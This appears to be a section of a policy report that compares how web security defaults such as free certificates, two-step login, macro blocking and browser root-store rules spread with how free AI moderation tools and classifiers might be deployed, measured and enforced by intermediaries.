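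In ISRG's *2019 Annual Report* (2019), Cisco engineer Alissa Cooper explains the company's support by saying that it used the certificates to make several of its products secure by default. She also mentions ISRG's modest budget, which made it realistic to rely on sponsors. The certificates covered 155 million domains in January 2019, so the previous year's spending was about two cents per domain, not counting donated hosting and services. A sponsor could get certificates for its customers and help the rest of the web for much less than it would cost to run a certificate authority alone.

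The older authorities did not cut their prices in response. The five largest charged an average of $178 for a one-year certificate in 2015 and $185 in 2019.

### Free safeguards for AI deployers

Several AI safeguards are now free, but most still leave work to the deployer. OpenAI runs a moderation endpoint, an online service that scores text and images for harmful content. *OpenAI Moderation*, a page of documentation from Mozilla.ai, lists 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and instructions for violence. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation information for developers* describes the service as free within certain rate limits. A deployer's programmers still have to send it each message and decide what to do with the scores. OpenAI says they can now get the scores and a model's answer in a single request. If the vendor of the furniture shop's chatbot never requests the scores, the service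 does not protect the shop.

Other developers give away classifiers that deployers can run themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that read a written policy and judge whether a piece of content breaks it. A deployer can change the rules by editing the policy, whereas an ordinary classifier learns its rules from thousands of labelled examples and must be retrained to change them. Mistral, Roblox, the Canadian research institute Mila and the safety companies Musubi and Zentropi have released classifiers too. Developers often build these for their own use first, which helps explain why they can give them away. Mistral, for instance, wanted its Shieldstral classifier to screen training data and moderate its own product Vibe, according to Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*.

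The closest equivalent to Let's Encrypt is ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that collects these classifiers and develops other free software. Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord announced it in February 2025. ROOST began with $28.5 million in money and in-kind contributions from its founding partners, more than nine times what Let's Encrypt spent in 2018. Its two main tools are Osprey, which applies a platform's rules to events such as logins and posts, and Coop, which helps staff review reported content. Discord built and donated Osprey. Discord's *How ROOST is Advancing Online Safety* gives two reasons: threats on poorly protected small platforms later reach larger ones, and Discord gets other contributors' improvements back.

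The evidence of use comes mainly from large platforms. Shen's *Osprey 1.1.0* reports that Osprey processes over 50 million events a day at organisations such as Bluesky and Discord. ROOST's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* reports that the Bluesky safety team's automated rules trigger more than 100,000 enforcement actions a day. Discord counts over 360 million users on platforms that use open safety tools. These figures don't show how many small organisations have adopted the tools. Both tools also suit a forum or social network better than a shop with a chatbot.

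In May 2026 ROOST acknowledged that Coop was hard for organisations to host themselves, and that it had not yet hired full-time engineers for its development team. Coop has since reached version 1.0, which needs less memory and can run on a small team's budget, according to AT Protocol's *Off Protocol Episode 9*. Musubi also sells a version that it manages for customers. This managed version may matter more to small organisations, since hosting companies similarly handled certificates for their customers.

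### How safetensors spread

A file format called safetensors has come closer to being free and automatic. Developers used to share models mainly as Python pickle files, which can run hidden code as soon as someone loads them. A safetensors file holds only the model's numbers and a description of their layout, so it contains no code to run when someone loads it. Hugging Face developed the format and, with the AI organisations EleutherAI and Stability AI, commissioned an outside security audit of it in 2023.

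Later that year, Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library began saving models as safetensors files by default. Developers who updated the library got the safer format without choosing it, much as administrators got SCSV, the protection against downgraded connections, through routine updates. Old pickle files remained, and the format does not control a model's outputs or actions once it is running. But it needs no policy, rarely inconveniences users and costs nothing extra per request.

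### What certificates had that AI safeguards lack

Most AI safeguards cost more to give away than website certificates do. One certificate serves a site for weeks however many visitors it has, but a classifier has to examine every message. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. At that level, it adds about 19% to the computing needed for everything else (16 ÷ 84). OpenAI reduces this computing by using small, fast classifiers to select the content that a larger model should examine. If the classifiers flag 5% of messages, the larger model skips the other 95%, including any that the classifiers should have flagged.

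Somebody has to keep paying these costs, and a free service can end when its owner's priorities change. Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, handled 500 million requests a day in February 2021, according to Jigsaw (2021), the Google unit behind it. It will close on 31 December 2026, and Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with migration. One administrator on the support site of Discourse, a maker of forum software, had described Perspective as the community's only toxicity tool. Let's Encrypt could also lose sponsors, but it has many, and its users can move to another certificate authority that supports ACME.

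A classifier is also harder to maintain than a certificate. Renewing a certificate means repeating the same exchange, while a classifier needs new training or a new policy when attackers change their methods. Visitors see a warning when a certificate expires, but a downloaded classifier that nobody has updated for two years keeps returning scores, and the deployer may not notice that it now misses most attacks.

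There is no equivalent of ACME for moderation either. Moderation services differ in their categories, scores and request formats, so a deployer that changes supplier may have to rewrite its software and choose new thresholds. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail puts OpenAI's endpoint behind a common interface, which can save some programming but doesn't make suppliers' definitions of "harassment" match. ROOST has proposed a shared vocabulary for safety decisions, but not shared rules. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding it needs* pointed out when ROOST launched that platforms have to write their own rules.

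Browsers check a site's certificate on every encrypted visit, but nobody routinely checks whether a chatbot has a working filter. In November 2026 ROOST announced independent research into how accurately tools detect child sexual abuse material. That should help organisations choose a tool, but it won't show which organisations use one. OpenAI can presumably see which customers call its moderation endpoint, but it can't directly see whether their chatbots then withhold flagged answers.

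## Switching the default on and checking that harm falls

Even a free and automatic safeguard can break customers' services on the day an intermediary switches it on. Since 2019, Google, Microsoft, GitHub, Amazon and the developers of PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, have changed security defaults for large numbers of people. Google and Microsoft each interrupted one of these changes partway. The cases suggest a sensible order of steps, but they offer less evidence of whether harm fell, because the companies published more about how many people they had covered than about harm.

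### How many people act when asked

Asking customers to turn on a safeguard themselves breaks nothing, but it often achieves little. Microsoft spent years promoting two-step login to organisations that use its cloud services. Weinert (2020), in *Introducing security defaults*, reports that, by the most optimistic measurement, only about 9% of those organisations' users ever encountered it.

Careful, personal requests can do much better. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial with the owners of 4,754 German websites. All the sites used Google Analytics, a service that counts visitors, without the option that shortens visitors' internet addresses before Google stores them. A German court had found this unlawful. The researchers sent letters or emails from a private citizen, a computer science group or a law group. Some messages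 mentioned only privacy, some mentioned the EU's data protection law, and others added the possible fines. After two months and one reminder, 56.6% of the contacted owners had fixed the problem, compared with 9.2% of a control group.

The best approach, a letter from the law group about legal compliance, reached 76.3%, while emails from computer scientists about privacy reached 33.9%. By mistake, all the law group's reminder letters mentioned fines, so the trial can't cleanly separate the effects of its different letters. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) also found that letters worked better than emails, in a randomised trial with 1,359 operators of German sites that were leaking technical information.

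Few intermediaries could match these rates with a mass mailing, because the owners in this trial faced legal liability, the fix had no drawbacks, and three researchers had looked up every address by hand. In some earlier studies that relied on public registers, more than half of the emails bounced. The lookup took 75 seconds per site, so covering the roughly 165,000 faulty sites that Maass and colleagues found would take about 3,400 hours. Almost a quarter of sites stayed unfixed even with the most effective letters. In a survey after the trial, 19.5% of owners admitted they hadn't known that their site ran Google Analytics, and a default protects such owners anyway.

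### The order of a rollout

The table combines steps from several companies, none of which followed all of them. GitHub and Google announced what they would monitor but not how bad the results would have to be for them to stop, so the last column is a judgement based on what went wrong in practice.

| Step | What the intermediary does | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure | Counts what the safeguard would block, without blocking it | A common legitimate use would fail and has no workaround |
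| 2. Offer | Lets volunteers turn the safeguard on | Volunteers turn it off again, or support staff can't solve their problems |
| 3. Test | Turns it on for a small random share of users | Failures exceed a limit set in advance, or affect services people can't do without |
| 4. New customers | Turns it on for every new account | Many opt out or give up during set-up |
| 5. Existing customers | Turns it on group by group, after giving notice | Lockouts or requests for help exceed what staff can handle |
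| 6. Exceptions | Removes temporary exemptions | The remaining users still have no alternative |

Stopping should mean going back to the previous step, so the intermediary needs a quick way to reverse the change before it starts.

### Measuring what would break

PyTorch's change shows what switching on a safer default can break. Many developers still share models as pickle files, which can contain hidden code. In 2022, PyTorch 1.13 introduced a safer loading mode that allows only a short list of operations needed to rebuild a model's numbers. Version 2.4 began warning developers that this mode would become the default, and in November 2024 the maintainers switched it on in test builds for version 2.6. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki listed what would stop working and how to permit exceptions.

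*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) later measured how much the change broke. It examined 1,426 popular collections on Hugging Face that offered models only as pickle files, and compared the operations in each file with PyTorch's list. In 219 collections, or 15.4%, at least one model would not load in the safer mode. Users had downloaded those 219 collections 79.6 million times in a month. The count required only public files, so anyone, including PyTorch's maintainers, could have made it before the change.

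Maintainers of some other libraries responded by turning the protection off. Flair, a library for analysing text, disables it in its own code because its models need operations not on the list, so someone who loads a Flair model with the newest PyTorch may reasonably but wrongly assume the safer mode is on. Counting installations of version 2.6 would therefore overstate how many people the default protects.

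An AI company can make a similar count for a content filter by running it on real requests and recording what it would have blocked. The company should set an end date for this stage, because many website owners who tested content security policies this way never began enforcing them.

### From volunteers to a random share

Volunteers are useful for finding faults, but they are a poor guide to how everyone else will react because they care about the safeguard and probably know how to turn it off. Testing on a random sample of ordinary users gives a better forecast, as in Google's 2025 experiment with HTTPS warnings.

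Google used both kinds of test for Chrome's SameSite default, which restricts cross-site cookies. The risk was that some logins would fail, because they pass a visitor from one site to another and back. Chromium's *SameSite Updates* gives the dates:

| Date | Who received the new setting |
|---|---|
| Early October 2019 | Half the users of Chrome's two earliest test versions, except those on company-managed computers |
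| 31 October 2019 | Half the users of the beta version, including company-managed computers |
| Week of 17 February 2020 | A small share of ordinary users |
| 2 and 9 March 2020 | Larger shares, still a minority |
| 3 April 2020 | No ordinary users, because Google reversed the change |
| 14 July 2020 | A gradually growing share again |
| 11 August 2020 | Everyone, as they restarted Chrome |

Google had planned to run the beta test one version earlier. It postponed the test after feedback from users and corporate customers, so that administrators would first have a setting to keep the old behaviour.

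Google reversed the change in April because of the pandemic, not because of a fault in the safeguard. Schuh (2020) wrote in *Temporarily rolling back SameSite Cookie Changes* that most of the web was ready, but that Google wanted banking, online grocery, government and healthcare sites to stay stable. A failure rate that was tolerable in February was no longer acceptable when people couldn't go to a bank branch instead. The pause took up more than three months of a rollout that lasted just under six. Google kept the setting on for half of its test users throughout, so developers could continue to find and fix problems.

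### New customers first, then existing ones

Microsoft introduced "security defaults" in October 2019, starting with new customers because they had no existing setup for the change to break. The package required two-step login and blocked older programs that couldn't handle it. By January 2020, it covered more than 60,000 new organisations and over 5,000 existing ones that had volunteered. Weinert reported that only a few hundred had opted out, mostly to use Microsoft's more detailed access controls. That is less than about 1%, though none of the organisations had used the package for much more than three months.

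In May 2022 Microsoft announced that it would extend the package to existing customers. Weinert (2022) explained in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* that it would start with those that had never used the package or the detailed controls and were not actively using the older programs. Administrators received an email and later a prompt, which they could postpone for up to 14 days or refuse. Once the package was on, employees had another 14 days to register a second factor. Starting with the easiest customers kept breakage low, but it also made early opt-out rates a poor forecast for the rest.

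Amazon changed the default in its S3 storage service only for new storage containers, called buckets. S3 files had always been private by default, but owners sometimes made them public by mistake. In 2018 Amazon added a setting that blocks public access. It later turned the setting on by default for buckets created on its website, and then for those created with software. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced the last change on 13 December 2022, began it on 5 April 2023 and finished by 28 April (AWS, 2023). Owners who want a public bucket can remove the block, according to AWS's *Heads-Up*.

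This broke no existing website, but it left every older bucket unchanged. AWS's *ACCT.08* still advises owners to turn on the block by hand for buckets created before 28 April 2023, but careless owners are the least likely to read that advice.

GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code, went further and made two-step login compulsory for people who contribute code. GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2022) describes a rollout in groups, chosen partly by how much damage a stolen account could do. Each person had about 45 days' notice and could then postpone for a week, after which GitHub blocked access until they enrolled. The company planned to check how many people in each group enrolled successfully, lost access or asked for help, and to adjust the size and timing of the next group.

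GitHub's two-step login requirement began on 13 March 2023. A year later, nearly 95% of users required to enrol in 2023 had done so, according to GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024). Requests for help with two-step login fell by a third, although many more people were using it. GitHub attributes the fall to its preparation, including a check-up 28 days after enrolment that helped 25% of users correct a mistake or replace a lost second factor before they locked themselves out.

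### Why Microsoft reversed its block on Office macros

Macros are small programs inside Word, Excel and other Office files. Businesses use them to automate work, but criminals also use them to install malicious software. For years, Office showed a warning when someone opened a file with macros, but the person could run them by clicking a button in the warning. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove the button for files from the internet. People could still run macros in those files, but only after changing the file's properties or using another approved method.

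According to The Stack, the block reached a preview version on 12 April 2022 and the Current Channel, the main version for ordinary users, on 6 June. By 6 July Microsoft had begun to remove it. The Hacker News (2022) quotes a Microsoft employee apologising for the company starting the reversal before announcing it. For a while, administrators could not know whether their users had the protection.

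Microsoft resumed the rollout on 27 July. Judging by its announcement, the main improvement was clearer instructions, for example on what to do with files on a shared network drive. Better instructions in April would probably have prevented much of the trouble. But for some customers, the safeguard itself was a problem. One commenter, whose business produced Excel reports, said clients complained about the block every day.

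Two other decisions limited the damage. Companies could block internet macros through their own policy settings, whatever the default was. Microsoft had also scheduled the change for later on the slower update channels, which many large organisations use. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* dates the change to October 2022 for one of those channels and January 2023 for another, so their administrators had months to prepare after the summer's problems.

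### Removing exceptions

Exceptions make a default easier to introduce, but they also weaken it. Office still runs macros from approved folders and from publishers the user trusts. It also runs them in files where the user enabled macros before the change, so malicious macros that someone approved in 2021 still run.

Google set time limits on many of its SameSite exceptions. Company administrators could restore the old cookie behaviour, an option Google promised to keep until at least July 2021. Chrome also let some cookies work as before for their first two minutes because certain logins needed it, and Chromium described this exception as temporary from the start. An announced end date gives site owners a reason to fix their sites. An intermediary should postpone the date if people who still use an exception have no other way to do legitimate work.

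A narrower exception can sometimes replace a broad one. Kellas and colleagues wrote a program that analyses a model library's code and works out which operations its files need. A library like Flair could then allow only those operations instead of switching off the whole protection. In tests, the program stopped all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. Most people wouldn't accept a default that blocks about one harmless model in five.

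### What the login figures show about harm

A high adoption rate doesn't prove that a safeguard prevented harm. HTTPS statistics count a phishing site with a valid certificate as a success, even though the fraudster running it can read everything visitors type. In 2024 GitHub published detailed figures on enrolment in two-factor authentication but no rate of stolen accounts, so its results show that developers can tolerate the requirement but don't show how many attacks it stopped.

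Google and Microsoft did publish figures on compromised accounts, meaning accounts that an attacker has got into.

| Who received two-step login | Published result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Over 150 million Google users, enrolled automatically | 50% decrease in compromised accounts | Google chose accounts that already had backup contact methods |
| Over 30 million organisations on Microsoft's security defaults | 80% less compromise than among all organisations | Most joined as new customers or had simple needs |
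| Microsoft's consumer accounts, 2014 to 2019 | Sixfold fall in the compromise rate | Microsoft introduced several measures, and attacks changed too |

*Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reports Google's 50% decrease "among those users", which sounds like a comparison of the same people before and after enrolment. But 9to5Google quotes the company as saying "compared to those not enrolled". That comparison would be weaker, because Google enrolled only accounts with suitable backup methods, according to *Making sign-in safer and more convenient* (Mardini and Kim, 2021). People who had added a phone number or second email address may also have had better passwords, so their accounts might have been safer even without enrolment.

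This is a selection effect, a difference caused by who is in each group rather than by the safeguard. Microsoft's 80% has the same problem, since a three-month-old firm has had little time to leak passwords or accumulate forgotten accounts. But the 80% also understates the safeguard's effect, because "all organisations" includes the protected ones. Suppose half of all organisations were protected and their compromise rate was 0.2 times the overall average. The other half's rate would be 1.8 times the average, so the protected organisations would have 89% less compromise than the unprotected ones. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell which error is larger.

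Another of Weinert's figures, that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts lacked two-step login, is also easy to misread. Most accounts lacked it anyway. Imagine 100,000 accounts, of which 9% use two-step login, as in Microsoft's estimate of 2020. If attackers get into 1,000 accounts and 999 of them lack it, the risks are

- with two-step login: 1 ÷ 9,000 = 0.011%
- without it: 999 ÷ 91,000 = 1.1%

Two-step login is associated with about a 99% lower risk, not 99.9%. This correlation may overstate the protection it provides, because the people who chose it probably took other precautions too.

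Comparing the same accounts before and after the switch controls for fixed differences between people, but not for changes over time, such as a large password leak or the arrest of a criminal group. To control for those too, the company needs data from the same months on similar accounts that don't have the safeguard yet.

### Attackers who switch methods

The macro block shows why checking whether a safeguard reduces harm requires counting more than the attacks it was built to stop. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, campaigns using Windows shortcuts or container files, which bundle other files together, rose by nearly 175%. Windows marks a downloaded container as coming from the internet but may not mark the document inside, so Office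 may not block that document's macros.

The two percentages don't show whether the total number of attacks rose or fell, because they have different starting counts. Computer Weekly gives counts for one type of macro, just under 70 campaigns in October and a little over 21 in June. Proofpoint says a single criminal group could visibly move the monthly figures. The figures also count campaigns rather than victims. The new methods may have fooled fewer people than macros did, which would make the block worthwhile even if attackers sent just as many emails.

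Nearly all of the fall came before most ordinary users got the block in June 2022. Proofpoint attributes this to attackers reacting to Microsoft's announcements. Comparing May with July would have missed most of the change, so the baseline for such a comparison has to start before the announcement.

Attackers may have to switch methods repeatedly. In early 2023 several groups sent malicious files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. IBM has seen very little of this since March 2023 and thinks the likely reason is Microsoft's decision to block dangerous attachments in OneNote that April. The decline apparently began before the block, so attackers' anticipation of it or some other cause may have contributed.

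### A measurement plan for a chatbot safeguard

Suppose the vendor of the furniture shop's chatbot serves 12,000 shops and wants to add a filter that stops the bot from revealing one customer's address to another. The vendor could track three measures.

| Measure | Calculation | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out rate | Shops that turn the filter off within 90 days ÷ shops that received it | Counting a move to a stricter filter as an ordinary opt-out |
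| False refusals | Harmless requests blocked ÷ all harmless requests | Relying on complaints, since most customers just leave |
| Incidents per deployer | Confirmed leaks ÷ all shops assigned to the group | Leaving out shops that opted out |

The vendor can estimate false refusals by having people read a random sample of blocked requests. If the filter blocks 5,000 of a million requests in a month and 100 of 400 sampled requests are harmless, the filter wrongly refused about 1,250 requests, or roughly one in 800. Many of these would be from customers asking for their own delivery address. Blocked requests don't include the leaks the filter missed, so the vendor has to look for those by running mock attacks and checking a sample of the answers the filter let through.

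To measure the filter's effect on incidents, the vendor should divide the shops at random into three groups of 4,000 and switch the filter on for one group at a time, using the groups still waiting as the comparison. Starting with the most important accounts, as GitHub did, protects them sooner but makes the groups too different to compare. A vendor that wants both early protection and comparable groups can sort shops by size or risk first and then assign them randomly within each category.

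Suppose each group had 80 leaks in the month before the vendor announced the filter. In the first month of the rollout, the group with the filter has 44 leaks and the next group, which doesn't have it yet, has 88. Comparing the first group only with its own past gives a fall of 45%. But leaks rose by 10% among shops without the filter, so the better estimate compares the two groups in the same month, which gives a fall of 50% (44 ÷ 88 = 0.5).

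Chance could account for part of this. For groups of equal size with a and b incidents, a rough 95% interval for the ratio is

(a ÷ b) × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)).

With 44 and 88 leaks, the interval runs from 0.35 to 0.72, so the filter probably prevented between 28% and 65% of leaks. With 4 and 8 leaks, the ratio is the same but the interval runs from 0.15 to 1.66, which is compatible with anything from an 85% fall to a 66% rise. A small vendor would have to wait longer, combine its data with other vendors' or count a more common event, such as near misses. The formula assumes that leaks are independent. If one attacker hits 30 shops in an afternoon, the vendor should treat that as closer to one event than to 30.

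Shops that opt out have to stay in their original group for this calculation. They may have unusual customers or careless staff, and removing them would bring back the selection effect that distorts the login figures. The vendor also has to look for leaks the same way in every group. If the filter comes with better logging, the protected shops may report more leaks only because they detect more of them.

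Attackers might also leave the protected shops for the waiting ones, which would make the filter look better than it is. The vendor can partly check for this by adding up the leaks in both groups. In the example, the total fell from 160 to 132, but it would have stayed at about 160 if attackers had only moved from one group to the other. The vendor should also watch for other ways of getting the same addresses, such as messages that trick the shop's staff.

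The comparison ends when the last group gets the filter, so the vendor has to decide in advance how long that group will wait. A delay of two or three months seems defensible when the harm is a leak of delivery addresses. The same delay would be much harder to justify for a safeguard against a danger to life, and the vendor might have to protect everyone at once and accept weaker evidence.

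## Refusing service to those who do not comply

Some customers will switch off a default. An intermediary that wants them to use the safeguard anyway can stop accepting traffic, certificates or customers without it. They can still leave it off, but they then lose access to the intermediary's users. Browser makers have used this power over certificate authorities for years, and in 2024 Gmail and Yahoo began using it on companies that send email in bulk.

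### How browsers decide which authorities to trust

A browser's list of accepted certificate authorities is called its root store. Chrome has run its own since 2022. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) sets the conditions for joining and staying on the list. An authority must follow the Baseline Requirements, which browser makers and authorities agree on in the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body. Chrome also adds its own rules. For example, it is removing root keys more than 15 years old, and from September 2027 it will generally accept no more than two root certificates from one company.

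An authority that Chrome rejects can keep issuing certificates, but few site owners would want one that triggers a warning in Chrome. According to Root Causes, a podcast about the certificate industry, every authority therefore ends up complying with Chrome's own rules, which gives those rules the same force as the Baseline Requirements.

Chrome usually removes an authority gradually. It sets a cut-off date and rejects only certificates issued after it, so older ones work until they expire. To tell when an authority issued a certificate, Chrome uses the timestamp from a public Certificate Transparency log, which the authority cannot backdate. In 2025 Chrome did this to two authorities, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, with a cut-off around 1 August. Google cited "a pattern of compliance failures" and unkept promises to improve. The two authorities' customers could switch to another authority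 at their next renewal. The decision did not apply to Chrome on iPhones, because Apple doesn't let Chrome use Google's own root store there.

### Symantec and compulsory logging

Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities when Google took action against it. In 2015 its staff had issued test certificates for google.com without Google's permission, and in early 2017 an outside researcher found more improper certificates. Google's engineers said the failures affected at least 30,000 certificates, while Symantec put the number at 127.

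Chrome rejected Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October, because rejecting them all at once would have put warnings on a large part of the web. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, which gave customers free replacements. Even so, more than 1% of the million most popular sites still had an affected certificate in October 2018, about a year after Google had published the final timetable. Mozilla postponed the last step in Firefox because of these sites.

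The Symantec case also helped make Certificate Transparency compulsory. After the 2015 incident, Google required Symantec to record all its new certificates in public logs from June 2016. It then extended the rule to every authority for certificates issued after April 2018. The logs made later refusals easier because anyone can search them for improper certificates, and Chrome can use their timestamps to enforce a cut-off date.

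### Shorter certificate lifetimes

In 2019 the CA/Browser Forum voted down a proposal to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 825 days to about 13 months. Browser makers supported it, but most certificate authorities did not. A few months later Apple announced that its products would reject certificates issued from September 2020 that were valid for more than 398 days. Certificates that failed on iPhones would have been hard to sell, so the authorities adopted Apple's limit.

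The Forum agreed to much shorter limits in April 2025, and this time no member voted against them. According to Encryption Consulting, a security company, the maximum fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. At 47 days, an owner has to renew a certificate about eight times a year, which is hardly practical by hand.

Automation also makes it quicker to leave an authority that browsers have rejected. In *CIOs listen up*, the technology journalist Mary Branscombe (2026) estimates that changing authority can take a year by hand but could take an afternoon with automation. From 15 March 2027 Chrome will require every authority it trusts to offer automated issuance and renewal for all its types of website certificate.

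### The P-256 deadline

On 3 December 2026 Google announced that Chrome intends to stop trusting certificate authorities' keys of a common type, ECDSA P-256, from 15 March 2027, only 102 days later (*Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, 2026). An authority signs certificates with its secret key, so an attacker who worked out that key could forge a certificate for any site, whereas one who worked out a single site's key could impersonate only that site.

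Most certificates belong to a chain. A root key signs an intermediate certificate, and the intermediate's key signs the site's certificate. Chrome will reject the chain if either of the authority's keys, root or intermediate, is P-256. It will not check the site's own key for now, though Google urges site owners to replace it as well.

| Who | What the change requires |
|---|---|
| Certificate authorities with P-256 keys | Issue certificates from a chain that uses other keys |
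| Hosting companies | Install replacements for the customers whose certificates they manage |
| Owners who manage their own certificates | Check the chain and replace an affected certificate before the deadline |
| Organisations with a private authority for internal systems | Nothing |
| Visitors | Nothing, but Chrome will show a full-page warning at sites that missed the deadline |

Ryan Hurst, who founded Google's certificate authority, found in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026) that eight of the 43 companies in Chrome's programme have P-256 keys. About 23% of all unexpired certificates depend on those keys. Google's authority accounts for 15.2 of those 23 percentage points, Sectigo 5.8 and SSL.com 2.0. Let's Encrypt isn't affected.

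Unlike Chrome's usual phase-outs, this rule applies to certificates regardless of when they were issued. Short certificate lifetimes make this tolerable. A 90-day certificate issued on the day of the announcement expires on 3 March, so an ordinary renewal will replace it in time if the authority has changed its chain by then. A 200-day certificate issued that day would last until 21 June, so its owner would have to replace it early. Hurst expects nearly all the affected certificates to expire before the deadline. The authorities have the harder job and must start it in December, when many companies avoid changing their systems.

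Google did not explain why it singled out P-256, as Martin (2026) notes in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate*. A day earlier, the US National Security Agency and other authorities had warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Mozilla is also abandoning P-256, according to AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026).

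The replacement keys are temporary. *Chrome's March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google aims to move by 2029 to cryptography that can also withstand quantum computers. Google's *moving forward together* says one of the new signatures can be more than 20 times the size of those in common use, and a secure connection often relies on more than five signatures. Because of their size, Chrome plans to support a new certificate format for them.

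### Gmail and Yahoo's rules for bulk senders

Email had methods for detecting forged senders long before most senders used them properly. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, DKIM signs each message, and DMARC sets out what happens when a message fails those checks.

In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that bulk senders would have to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC from February 2024. Google applied the rule to anyone sending more than about 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders also had to keep spam complaints below 0.3% and let people unsubscribe from marketing messages with one click. Gmail first returned temporary errors for a small share of messages that broke the rules. In April 2024 it began rejecting a small percentage of them, which it increased over time.

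Google later reported 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, or 265 billion fewer in 2024. Other email providers have copied the approach. In May 2025, Microsoft applied similar requirements to those who send high volumes of email to Outlook.com. It had planned to start by sending noncompliant messages to the junk folder, but decided to reject them instead. Google tightened its own enforcement that November.

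The 65% fall is large, and its timing makes the rules a likely cause, but Google published no comparison with similar senders that the rules didn't cover. The figure also doesn't measure fraud, because criminals can authenticate mail from domains they own.

Senders also had little reason to do more than the rules required. Gmail accepts a DMARC record that only monitors forged messages, and many popular sites have stopped at that stage. When a gatekeeper accepts the weakest setting, many of those who have to comply will probably choose it.

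### What makes a refusal work

A refusal needs a visible signal of compliance, a deadline, an affordable way to comply, and customers who can't easily leave. A simple model shows how these combine. Suppose a deployer loses access when the gatekeeper notices that it lacks a safeguard. It then has a financial reason to comply if

c < b + d × min(V, w).

Here c is the cost of complying, b is the deployer's own benefit from the safeguard, d is the chance that the gatekeeper notices a violation, V is the value of the access at stake, and w is the cost of moving to another supplier. The formula uses the smaller of V and w because a deployer that can move for less than V loses only w when it is refused service.

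For a website and Chrome, d is close to 1 because the browser checks every certificate. No other supplier can give the site access to Chrome's users, so w is at least as large as V. Free, automated certificates keep c low. The deadline matters because c is much higher for someone who has to comply overnight.

Suppose a chatbot vendor would have to spend $2,000 on a safeguard that mainly protects strangers, so b, the vendor's own benefit, is zero. The vendor's access to a model is worth $100,000 a year, but it could switch to another model for $5,000. If the developer would catch 30% of violators, the expected loss is 0.3 × $5,000 = $1,500, which is less than the price of the safeguard, so the vendor has no financial reason to comply. If all the suitable developers had the same rule, switching would no longer help, and the expected loss would be 0.3 × $100,000 = $30,000. But competing developers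 that agree to refuse customers may break competition law.

### Could AI gatekeepers do the same?

The entries below are judgements about typical cases.

| Gatekeeper | Can it see compliance? | Can those affected comply cheaply? | Can they easily leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Yes, on every encrypted visit | Yes, if they automate certificates | Not without losing its users |
| Large mailbox provider | Yes, in every message | Usually, after some set-up | Not without losing its users |
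| Model developer | Only for what passes through its API | Yes, for checks the developer supplies | Often |
| Cloud platform | For services and settings it hosts | Yes, for built-in filters and logs | With some work |
| App store | For features a reviewer can find | Yes, for a notice or a reporting button | With difficulty on phones |

A model developer can close an account in minutes, but it sees only part of the finished product. In the furniture shop's case, the developer can see that the chatbot asked to issue a refund. It can't see whether the vendor's software waited for a person to approve the refund. Many customers can also leave easily because they already use several models, so a developer acting alone would have little leverage over them. It would have more leverage over a vendor that depends on one model's particular abilities.

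A cloud platform can inspect more of a product if the deployer runs all of it there. It could, for instance, refuse to start a public chatbot that has logging turned off. Moving to another cloud may also mean moving the customer database and rewriting software, so w is often higher than for a model alone. But if a deployer gets its model from one cloud and keeps everything else on another, neither cloud can inspect the whole product.

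App stores are the closest equivalent to browsers, since they already review software before listing it. Since early 2024, Google's Play store has required apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output. In November 2025, Apple added a rule requiring apps to get permission before sharing personal data with outside AI services. A reviewer can find a reporting button or a consent screen in minutes, but can't tell from a few questions whether a filter will keep working over months of use. These rules also don't cover chatbots on ordinary websites. The furniture shop's website platform could fill that gap by refusing to list plug-ins that fail its tests.

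Where the signal is weak, the intermediary could start by refusing only new customers, much as Chrome usually rejects only an authority's new certificates. This would give existing deployers time to comply and limit the damage if the test proved unreliable. The same deadline may not suit every deployer, because wrongly refusing service to a hospital's chatbot would be more serious than refusing it to a sofa shop's.

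### Who holds the gatekeepers to account?

Few people would object to Chrome rejecting a careless certificate authority, but the same power lets Google, a private company, set terms for people who have no say in them. Chrome's policy allows Google to act "as it deems appropriate and at its sole discretion".

Chrome's rules also affect people who don't use certificates for websites. Some organisations use public certificates to prove one machine's identity to another, and Chrome's policy requires certificate authorities to stop including the permission needed for this. In *Massive change in Public Cert behaviour coming soon*, posted to a network operators' mailing list, Constable (2025) objected that "The TLS world is not just Web Browsers". DigiCert says that only customers who identify machines this way need to act. Encryption Consulting advises them to set up a private authority, but warns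 that a badly managed move could cause outages.

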